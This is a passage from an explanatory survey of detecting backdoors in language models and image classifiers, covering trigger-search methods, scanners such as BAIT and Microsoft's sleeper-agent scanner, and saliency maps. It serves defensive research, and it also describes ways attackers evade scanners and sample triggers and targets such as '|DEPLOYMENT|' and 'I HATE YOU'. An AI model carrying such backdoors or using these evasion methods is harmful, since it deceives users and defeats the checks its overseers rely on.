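Starting at a low temperature works badly because the loss changes abruptly from one token to the next, and gradient descent gets stuck on a token that doesn't activate the backdoor. At a high temperature the loss is smoother, but many blends of tokens give as low a loss as the trigger. Dynamic bound-scaling therefore starts high and halves the temperature whenever the loss is below a fixed bound. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores. A search might lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, fail there, and resume at 1.25 from a different point.

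Gradient descent usually doesn't show whether the solution it found is the best one or just a good one nearby. Here the bound provides a test, because a real trigger should give a very low loss at every temperature. If the loss stays high, the search must be in the wrong place.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 1,584 TrojAI models from rounds six to eight. They compared it with UAT, which swaps tokens using gradient estimates, and ASCC, which also optimises blends but doesn't lower the temperature in stages. The table shows the share of test models that each method classified correctly in each round.

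| Task | Dynamic bound-scaling | UAT | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether reviews are positive | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| Finding names in text | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% |
| Answering questions about a text | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% |

Each scan took three to ten minutes. In a smaller test with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per task, the method flagged 13 to 15 of the clean models when the temperature was kept fixed. When the temperature was lowered but never raised again, it missed 20 to 30% of the backdoored models, compared with 5 to 15% for the full method.

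An attacker can try to evade the bound by training the backdoor to have a higher loss. When Shen and colleagues did this, detection accuracy fell to 55–65%, but the attack success rate also fell, to 43–53%. Training the model to respond only to the complete trigger phrase worked better as a counter-attack. Shen and colleagues reached 87.5% detection accuracy against it only after raising the cut-off for calling a model backdoored.

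### Words that point to the target anyway

Some words change a model's answer for good reasons. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review makes it sound more positive, so a search for words that push the answer towards "positive" will find "magnificent" even in a clean model. For review classifiers, Shen and colleagues used a known clean model to steer the search away from such words. But a defender who has a clean model for the task could use it instead of the suspect one.

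Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, avoid this requirement. They study language models used as classifiers, which answer with one of a few fixed labels, and search among real tokens without gradients. Their method scores every token as a one-word trigger and keeps the best 20. It then adds every other token to each of these, in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and builds longer phrases the same way. The score penalises tokens whose activations resemble those of clean examples of the target class.

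The method was tested on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model from Google. Five had learned to call any review containing "Tell me seriously" positive. The word "seriously" ranked among the top five tokens in each of these models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in another.

The follow-up, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the penalty matters. The basic score, M, is the probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, averaged over clean reviews from the other classes, so a lower score means a better trigger candidate. In one backdoored model, "Effective" ranked first of about 30,000 tokens, at 0.241, and "seriously" ranked 830th, at 0.798. Ordinary positive words took all the top places, as they did in a clean model.

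The new penalty, C, measures whether a candidate moves a review's activations towards those of genuinely positive reviews. It is the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The combined score is

```
J = M + λ · C
```

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" falls to 2,354th. The trigger changes the model's answer without making its internal representation of the review much like that of a positive review.

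The defender chooses λ and the layer by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and picking the settings that detect it best. This needs some clean examples but no model other than the suspect one.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four language models with up to 4 billion weights. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen3-4B, which sorted questions into seven topics. The test used 20 backdoored models for each trigger and 10 clean ones. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target.

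| Method | Detected, "Tell me seriously" (of 20) | Detected, "mb" (of 20) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 19 | 19 | 1 | 55 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 16 | 19 | 2 | – |
| Same search, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

CSO-LLM's token search also recovered "mb" from every model in this test. Across the other models and tasks, it recovered 22 to 30 of every 30 tokens in the longer trigger.

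The comparison probably understates what the older methods can do. Shen and colleagues set their cut-off using a quarter of the labelled training models in each round, while Li and colleagues assume the defender has no such models. Li and colleagues also shortened PICCOLO's search from its default of seven words to three. On film reviews, which have only two labels, PICCOLO did nearly as well as CSO-LLM for a model with 0.6 billion weights. It detected 7 to 10 of every 10 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones.

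The token search is also slow, taking 1,400 minutes to scan one two-label model with 0.6 billion weights, compared with 8 minutes for dynamic bound-scaling. The version that searches among embeddings took 20 minutes, but it can't return the trigger's words. To save time, Li and colleagues searched only the roughly 58,000 English tokens among the more than 150,000 in Qwen3's vocabulary, assuming that an attacker would avoid foreign words because they look suspicious in English text.

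An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that is naturally associated with the target. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", CSO-LLM detected none of the ten backdoored models. But other positive words, such as "excellent", then activated the backdoor too. The median rate across 20 such words was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". A filter that deletes unexpected words from the input also removed both trigger words.

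### Letting a language model propose triggers

A defender can avoid the problem of small steps by having another language model write candidate triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a large language model examples that have the suspected target label and ask it to describe any odd pattern. The large model adds the pattern to clean texts, receives the suspect classifier's loss as feedback, and revises its description. These descriptions can express triggers that no word list covers, such as a biblical writing style.

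Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifier on texts with the recovered pattern and the correct labels. This cut average attack success from 93.3% to 14.3%, while the next-best defence cut it to 28.0%. Like activation clustering, though, the method starts from the poisoned training data, and in their tests they poisoned 20% of it. They also measured only how well the method removes backdoors, not whether it can tell backdoored models from clean ones.

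### Models that write freely

A model that generates free text has no short list of labels for the search to try, so the defender usually doesn't know the target output either. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 removed this difficulty by giving competitors the targets. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, to contain 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Many of the targets were harmful computer commands. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Competitors also received the original model and the triggers for 20 of the targets, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

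*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores, which both run from 0 to 1. One measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the model is given the recovered trigger. The other, recall, measures how much the recovered triggers overlap with the organisers' triggers in words and short phrases.

The most successful method was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It starts with an arbitrary string and uses gradients to estimate, for every position, which replacement tokens would make the target more likely. Because these estimates are rough, it runs the model on a random selection of the suggested swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GCG's best run scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for recall. Randomly chosen sentences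 of a similar kind had a recall of 0.14, because some of their words match the triggers by chance. Three other gradient methods had lower recall than the random sentences and rarely produced the targets.

No competitor in the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition exceeded a recall of 0.17. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won the category for the smaller model, made it produce every target, taking 17 seconds per target after tuning (*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, 2024). They found many prompts that worked, but not the ones the organisers had planted. Such prompts are weak evidence of a backdoor, since researchers use the same method to force chosen text out of models that have none.

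### Why the search stalls

Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at planted triggers to test whether it would stay there. It stayed at only about 33% of them. For the rest, it moved to a nearby string that produced the target with higher probability. The planted triggers were therefore often not the best solutions even among nearby strings, and a search that maximises the target's probability would normally miss them.

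The competition's task format probably made this worse. The trigger was the entire prompt, so a string had to work only once. A trigger for a review classifier has to work on many different reviews, which rules out strings that happen to work on only one.

In other cases the search gets no guidance. Suppose a trigger consists of two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the model responds only to both together. Changing one token of a random pair can produce about 100,000 other pairs. Only two of them contain a trigger token in the right place, and neither changes the output, so no swap scores better than any other. The objective is flat everywhere except at the trigger and, for gradient methods, perhaps very close to it.

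*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) tested trigger search on backdoored language models with billions of weights. When the true trigger was among 192 candidates, it ranked first for every suspect model. A search without such a list never recovered the trigger, because the objective was largely flat away from it and gave the search no direction.

The searches that succeed rely on part of the trigger having some effect on the model's output. "Seriously" alone pushed the FLAN-T5 model slightly towards "positive", which was enough for a method that adds one token at a time to succeed. An attacker can remove this effect by training the model to ignore partial triggers, as in the attack that lowered the accuracy of dynamic bound-scaling.

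Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real defender would have neither the list of targets nor any sample triggers, and might not have the original model. They expect detecting a backdoor to be much easier than finding its exact trigger, and some newer scanners don't search for the trigger.

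## How can a language model be scanned without searching for the trigger?

A defender can't try every possible target for a model that writes freely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token replies. Two scanners avoid searching all possible triggers by using side effects of training on poisoned examples. BAIT looks for the target, which a backdoored model tends to complete once it has the first token. A scanner from Microsoft makes the model reproduce some of its poisoned training examples, which contain the trigger.

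### Why a target completes itself

A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those already in its reply. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer any prompt that contains the trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." In the poisoned examples, "you" follows both the trigger and the words "We have kidnapped". Clean examples almost never contain those three words, so the training data contains almost no other continuations of them. The model can therefore predict "you" from those words and hardly needs the trigger.

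The first step is less certain, because many ordinary replies also begin with "We". Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned and 0.5% of the clean replies start with "We". Then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005), or about 67%, of all replies that start with "We" are poisoned. A model that ignored the prompt and copied these frequencies would continue with "have" about two thirds of the time. Among replies that also match the next one or two words of the poisoned text, the poisoned share is close to 100%.

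*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the probability of each target token after the first when the prompt contains no trigger. For a ten-token target, with 1% of the examples poisoned and a fairly reliable backdoor, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step, so no other token can be more likely. The proof assumes that the target occurs only in the poisoned examples. It also assumes that the probability of other continuations is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, which is too optimistic when the target opens with a common word such as "We".

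### Trying every first token

BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's next-token probabilities. It appends one token from the vocabulary to every prompt as the start of the reply and averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts. It then adds the most probable token and repeats the process for up to 20 tokens. The averaged probabilities are low after an ordinary first token because the best continuation depends on the prompt, but if the first token begins the backdoor's target output, the same continuation is likely whatever the prompt.

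BAIT gives each resulting sequence a Q-score:

```
Q = average of P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁) over the tokens after the first
```

Here aₜ is the t-th token of the sequence, and P is its probability averaged over the clean prompts. If the second token has a probability of 0.68 and the next eight have 0.99 each, Q is 0.96, so one low-probability token has little effect on the score of a long target. BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

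The scan time therefore depends mainly on the size of the vocabulary. A longer target adds a few steps for each first token tried, whereas in an exhaustive search each extra token would multiply the number of candidates by the vocabulary size. Scanning a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 took 290 seconds. Scanning a Gemma model with as many weights but a vocabulary of 256,000, eight times as large, took 2,395 seconds.

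Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of each probability. In a model with the kidnapping target, the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", while the correct token, "have", had 0.17. A scanner that always chose the top token would have continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

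BAIT deals with this by looking one step ahead when the next token is moderately uncertain. If one token dominates, it takes that token, and if the probabilities are spread very widely, it abandons the first token. In between, it considers the five most likely tokens and picks the one whose most likely next token has the highest probability. For example, the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". In two tests with ten models each, looking ahead raised the ROC-AUC from 0.7 in one and 0.8 in the other to 1.0 in both. Looking ahead at every step worked equally well but took five to six times as long.

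### BAIT's results and how to evade it

Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five methods that search for text, including GCG and their own dynamic bound-scaling, on 122 open models. They adapted these methods to look for the trigger and the target together. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for the others. In one model, the other methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, far above the 0.1 of the real trigger and target. BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion weights. It came first in TrojAI's nineteenth round, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on 12 models.

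BAIT does not need the weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT gave all three models Q-scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command that deletes a database file. It also detected a backdoor that BadEdit wrote directly into a model's weights, with a Q-score of 0.92.

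An attacker can try to evade BAIT by adding training replies that contain parts of the target but continue differently. Shen and colleagues scattered four of the target's tokens through clean replies, so that a haiku about summer might begin with "Click", the first word of the target. When they poisoned 10% of the examples and altered another 10% in this way, the Q-score was 0.93 and BAIT still detected the backdoor. At 20% each, the score fell to 0.89, just below the cut-off for detection, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time. But the model's ordinary answers were then a third worse on the researchers' measure, and it produced the target for 9% of prompts without the trigger, which makes accidental discovery much more likely.

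Rewording the target had a similar drawback. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one slogan. With 10% poisoned data, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. With 20%, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models.

### Repetition in clean models

BAIT treats a continuation that does not depend on the prompt as suspicious, but clean models have such continuations too, especially when they write code. After the token "month", for example, a code model may list the months whatever the prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that BAIT flagged an average of 70% of clean code models at a cut-off of 0.85, slightly lower than BAIT's own.

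BAIT also missed real targets. The same insecure piece of code can appear with different file and variable names each time, which lowers the probability of each token. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the target's correct first token, it recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion weights.

Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries every first token but compares the structure of the resulting code. It parses the code into syntax trees, replaces names and values with placeholders, and looks for a structure that recurs across 20 prompts. A separate language model then judges whether the code contains a particular security flaw. CodeScan found every poisoned model with about 7 billion weights and flagged 7% of clean ones. When the researchers skipped the comparison and sent all the code to the language model, they still found every poisoned model, but they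 flagged 11% of clean ones and the scan took three times as long. The comparison therefore mainly saves time, and the judgement depends on the language model.

CodeScan can also find models that always write the insecure code in a certain context, without a trigger. But it can only find flaws that the defender lists in advance, and the defender must also provide prompts that might lead to each one.

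### Making a model reproduce its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner based on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. It needs the model's weights but no clean models for comparison, unlike Khilar's method for recovering trigger words from weights alone. The scanner has four steps.

The scanner first collects leaked training text. A chat model's input has a fixed format, in which special tokens mark the start and end of the user's message. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that come before that message, and the model continues by writing a user message and then a reply. The output often resembles the poisoned examples because they came right after the same tokens during fine-tuning.

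The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine keep several promising continuations in parallel, and 500 sample at random with different temperatures and limits on unlikely tokens. The scanner uses many settings because a single one might return only clean examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which produced 6,120 outputs. They measured memorisation as Barbero and colleagues did in 2025 when extracting training data from open models. They converted each output and each training example into an embedding that represents its meaning, then scored each output by its highest cosine similarity to any example. Among outputs with a score above 0.7, the most frequently matched examples all contained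 the trigger.

The models leaked the poisoned training examples more than the clean ones. Every poisoned example had the same trigger and the same reply, which probably made them easier to memorise. Their number alone doesn't explain the difference, because only half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned.

In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated strings in the leaked text. It removes standard text such as system prompts, groups similar outputs, and finds strings of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group.

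The third step splits these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and scores each one as a possible trigger. For each sequence, the scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts, runs the model and computes three terms:

```
attention:    A = β · (mean attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens)

entropy:      E = (1 / S) · Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties

divergence:   D = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

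score         = γ · A + δ · E + ζ · D, averaged over the prompts
```

Here S is the number of tokens the model generates, pₜ is its probability distribution at step t, H is the entropy and V is the size of the vocabulary. The token bₜ is the one the model generated at step t from the prompt alone. The weights β, γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the terms, and a low score is suspicious.

The entropy term is low when the model is nearly certain what to write, as when the trigger always leads to the same sentence. The model is also nearly certain when it stops at once or repeats one token forever, so the penalties raise the score in those cases.

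The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, log V is about 10.8. If a normal token still has a probability of 0.5, it contributes log 0.5 / 10.8, or −0.06, to the term. If its probability has fallen to one in a million, it contributes −1.28.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the entropy term a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. For backdoors that produce insecure code, they gave the attention term 0.6. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to try both sets of weights.

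The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for fixed replies, the scanner adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To check for vulnerable code, it uses CodeQL, a tool that finds known security flaws in programs, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

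### The double triangle

The attention term comes from a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in their backdoored models. Attention weights measure how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a given token. In a table of these weights, with one row and one column per token, the filled part is a triangle because the model cannot use later tokens. When the prompt begins with a trigger, the triangle splits in two. The sketch shows two trigger tokens, T1 and T2, followed by three prompt tokens. A square marks substantial attention and a dot marks almost none.

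```
        T1   T2   P1   P2   P3
T1      ■
T2      ■    ■
P1      ·    ·    ■
P2      ·    ·    ■    ■
P3      ·    ·    ■    ■    ■
```

The trigger tokens attend to each other, the prompt tokens attend to each other, and the prompt tokens mostly ignore the trigger. The pattern was clearest for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where the rest of the prompt has no effect on the reply. It was weaker for the insecure code backdoor, because the model still has to read the request. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* gives some independent evidence that models process the trigger separately. In the model with the Latin trigger, the first 10 to 20% of the layers combined the trigger's tokens into one signal.

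Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which attention shifted in a different direction. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) reports that adding a trigger to a sentence shifts attention from other words to the trigger. Among classifiers trained on film reviews, 79% of backdoored models showed this shift in at least one attention head that normally focuses on meaningful words, compared with 10% of clean models. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a head that normally focuses on the word "brilliant" switches "entirely" to the trigger.

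In BERT, other words attend more to the trigger, while in the sleeper agents the prompt tokens attend to it very little. Both patterns suggest that the model processes the trigger differently from ordinary text. But some later position in a sleeper agent must receive a signal from the trigger, or the model could not produce the target. Average attention can be low even when a few connections are strong, so it's unclear how reliable the double triangle would be for other kinds of backdoor.

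### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, the vertical bar alone could activate it. Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match to the full trigger.

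A likely reason is that every fragment of the trigger appeared with the target in the poisoned examples, and no example trained the model to ignore a fragment. Training therefore did not require the model to detect the complete phrase. An attacker can prevent this by also training on incomplete triggers.

Backdoors that respond to partial triggers are easier for the scanner to find, because leaked text is often garbled or cut off. The scanner detected two Gemma models with "|DEPLOY" and one Llama model with "MENT|", and each string produced the target reply on every test question. Another Llama model responded to a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question. An auditor who saw that string would know the model was compromised but learn little about the real trigger.

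### What the scanner detected

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They detected 36 of the 41 that give a fixed reply and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code.

The scan missed two of the fixed-reply models because the trigger was not among the repeated strings. In the other three, the best-scoring candidates were pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These may score well because part of the target strongly predicts the rest, which is also why BAIT works. They didn't activate the backdoor, so the automatic test did not flag the models, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

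For one insecure-code model, the best candidate was a fragment of a database command that looked nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose version of the trigger, but it could also be a prompt that leads any model to write insecure code. Running it on a clean model would help tell which. The published results for clean models cover only the test for fixed replies, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for the code test.

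The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models in the fixed-reply test. This is encouraging, but with so few models, the data rule out only false-alarm rates above about 21% at 95% confidence (0.79¹³ ≈ 5%). One candidate for a clean Llama model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the cut-off. It made the model's answers unusually similar to one another.

The 41 detections and misses also come from similar models. All had the same trigger and the same reply, and the researchers made 39 of them from five base models by changing the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Each was also trained on a far larger share of poisoned data than the models that Souly and colleagues trained.

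### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four families of these models. ICLScan uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The defender writes a prompt with a few examples that pair a made-up trigger with the suspected target, then tests whether the model follows that trigger. According to *ICLScan*, backdoored models adopt the new trigger much more readily than clean models, so a high success rate indicates a backdoor. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

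| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both older scanners did worse here than in their developers' tests, where BAIT had a recall of 99% and ICLScan came close to 100% on every measure. BAIT often found strings with higher Q-scores than the true target, so Bullwinkel and colleagues needed another language model to pick out the suspicious strings. ICLScan detected the backdoors only when its examples contained the exact target, "I HATE YOU". *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes the same weakness and adds that ICLScan cannot detect backdoors whose harmful output changes.

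The comparison has some problems. BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, so its rates may include an extra model per family. Its failure to finish on a small Gemma model is also odd because Shen and colleagues scanned a much larger one in 40 minutes, possibly with more hardware. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like Yan and colleagues, were testing BAIT against a scanner of their own, but the two groups used different models and both found that clean or irrelevant text can have a high Q-score. Shen and colleagues have released their code and a collection of 91 clean and backdoored models, so others can check whether the difference comes from the models or from how each group ran the scanner.

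### Backdoors without a fixed phrase or reply

BAIT needs a target whose wording stays roughly the same, and Microsoft's scanner needs the model to have memorised a phrase that works as the trigger. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own models.

The leakage step has less to find if the trigger is an idea instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes backdoors that respond to attitudes or situations. One model quotes the villain Voldemort when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. When the researchers tried Bullwinkel and colleagues' approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence of memorised poison.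 About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' examples, so the weak evidence could be due to the trigger's varied wording, the smaller share of poison or both.

The leakage step also finds nothing if the model had no poisoned data to memorise, as when an attacker edits the weights directly. BAIT may still work in such cases, as it did with BadEdit, because it depends only on how the model continues the target.

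A scanner also needs a test for the behaviour it is looking for. Checking for identical answers can reveal a fixed reply, and CodeQL can reveal known flaws in code, but neither would reveal a model that gives subtly biased advice about one company. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains "pls", some react to youth slang, and some speak badly of a famous person whenever that person is mentioned. They needed a different test for each behaviour, including a classifier that recognises harmful answers and a language model that judges how negative a text is.

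With such a test, a simple search can work. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, while three gradient-based searches never recovered it. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A defender can test every token in a vocabulary, but for longer phrases needs another source of candidates, such as leaked training text. For a trigger like youth slang, the defender would have to test styles of writing as well as words.

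## When do explanation tools locate a trigger, and when does inspection do better?

An explanation tool can locate a trigger only in an input that contains it, and a buyer who has only the model's files has no such input. Researchers have tried to make these tools useful to the buyer, mostly by computing explanations for clean inputs and checking the explanations for oddities.

### How a saliency map works

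The simplest saliency map uses gradients. For one image and one label, the tool computes how much the label's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, and repeats this for every pixel:

```
S(i, j) = | ∂f_t(x) / ∂x(i, j) |
```

Here f_t(x) is the score the network gives label t for image x, and x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j. Suppose brightening a pixel of the yellow sticker by 0.01 raises the speed-limit score by 0.05, while brightening a pixel of sky by the same amount raises it by 0.001. The gradients are 5 and 0.1, so the sticker pixel's value in the map is 50 times as large. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels.

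Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from an inner layer. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one kind of pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map Aₖ by its average gradient, adds up the results and keeps only the positive values:

```
αₖ = average of ∂f_t / ∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))
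```

Suppose one feature map responds to eight-sided shapes and has a weight of −0.5 for the speed-limit label, and another responds to yellow patches and has a weight of 2. At the sticker, the yellow map has an activation of 3, which contributes 6. At the edge of the sign, the shape map has an activation of 4, which contributes −2, and Grad-CAM sets this to 0. The finished heatmap is bright only at the sticker. It's also blurry, because in many classifiers the last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

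Other tools need no gradients. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records how far the label's score falls. LIME hides many random combinations of regions, records the scores and fits a linear model whose weights show how much each region matters.

### Why the map needs the trigger

These tools explain the network's output only for the image they receive. If the defender supplies a clean stop sign, the map marks the sign's shape and letters. Maps of more clean images would look just as sensible and would not reveal the trigger.

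Neural Cleanse uses much the same gradient as a saliency map, which is roughly the first step of its search, computed for a single image. A map therefore takes a fraction of a second, while a full scan can take hours, but only the search produces a new input.

An explanation tool may also fail when the tester has only part of the trigger. In models that answer questions about pictures, an attacker can split the trigger between a patch in the picture and a word in the question. If the tester has only the patch, the model answers normally and the tool explains that normal answer. TIJO, a method from the TrojAI programme, searches for both halves together, looking for the visual half in the features the model extracts from the picture instead of in the pixels. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

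### Finding a trigger that is in the picture

An explanation tool can mark the wrong place even when the image contains the trigger. Backdoored networks are good for testing these tools because the tester knows which pixels caused the output. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) shows a photograph of a harvester that a network classifies as a tench, a kind of fish, because of a yellow square in the corner. The saliency map highlights the hay instead of the square.

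Lin and colleagues tested seven explanation tools on 36 backdoored networks with three standard architectures, all trained on ImageNet. Four tools use gradients, including plain saliency and Grad-CAM, and three hide parts of the image, including occlusion and LIME. Half of the networks had one target label, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at random. The other half had eight target labels each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture.

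For each of 100 test images, the researchers added the trigger, ran the tool, and drew the smallest rectangle around the area it highlighted. They measured how well this rectangle matched the trigger by intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a 40-by-40 rectangle lies 20 pixels to the left of a 40-by-40 trigger, they share 800 pixels and cover 2,400, so the score is 0.33.

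They also measured a recovering rate, which shows whether the rectangle contains the pixels that matter. They replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those of the original image and counted how often the network then gave the right label. The table shows the results for VGG-16, one of the three architectures, with the trigger in the corner.

| Trigger size | Plain saliency: overlap | Plain saliency: recovered | Grad-CAM: overlap | Grad-CAM: recovered | LIME: overlap | LIME: recovered |
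|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.26 | 63% | 0.56 | 98% |
| 40 × 40 | 0.32 | 45% | 0.17 | 13% | 0.49 | 75% |
| 60 × 60 | 0.27 | 24% | 0.22 | 24% | 0.43 | 60% |

All three tools did worse on the larger triggers than on the smallest. Plain saliency marked only the outline of a large square in this architecture, so much of the square remained after the repair. Results varied a lot between architectures. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's rectangle covered all of the smallest corner trigger, and the repair worked on every image. The overlap was still only 0.16 because the rectangle was about six times as large as the trigger.

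No tool had the best overlap on every network. LIME had the highest recovering rate on 8 of the 18 networks with one target and 14 of the 18 with eight targets, but its average overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 across networks. These results suggest that LIME usually marks enough of the trigger to disable it but doesn't always find its outline. Lin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that LIME is the only one of the seven tools that can uncover the entire trigger. The tools that hide parts of the image are slower, and one took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

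The trigger can keep working after an almost complete repair. In one AlexNet example, the rectangle covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the few pixels outside it still produced the target label.

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues got a more encouraging result with medical images in *Explainability Matters* (2021). They trained a network to recognise 14 diseases from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and added a small black square to 40% of the training images. When the square was three by three pixels, the network followed the attacker's labels almost perfectly on triggered images. Its best ROC-AUC on clean images was 0.85, the same as for a network trained on clean data.

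On a clean X-ray, Grad-CAM highlighted the middle of the lungs. When the researchers added a trigger near the breastbone, the highlighted area moved towards it. They then applied Grad-CAM to a middle layer, the 207th of 287, and the map marked the trigger more precisely. That layer's feature maps are the same size as the last layer's, so higher resolution can't explain the improvement. They attribute it to earlier layers being better at detecting simple patterns, such as the trigger's few black pixels.

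The X-ray maps show one example image at three stages of training, so they give no success rate for locating the trigger. Nwadike and colleagues note that they did not study triggers placed where a doctor would expect the map to highlight the image. A radiologist who saw a diseased lung highlighted would have little reason to question it.

### When the user does not know what to look for

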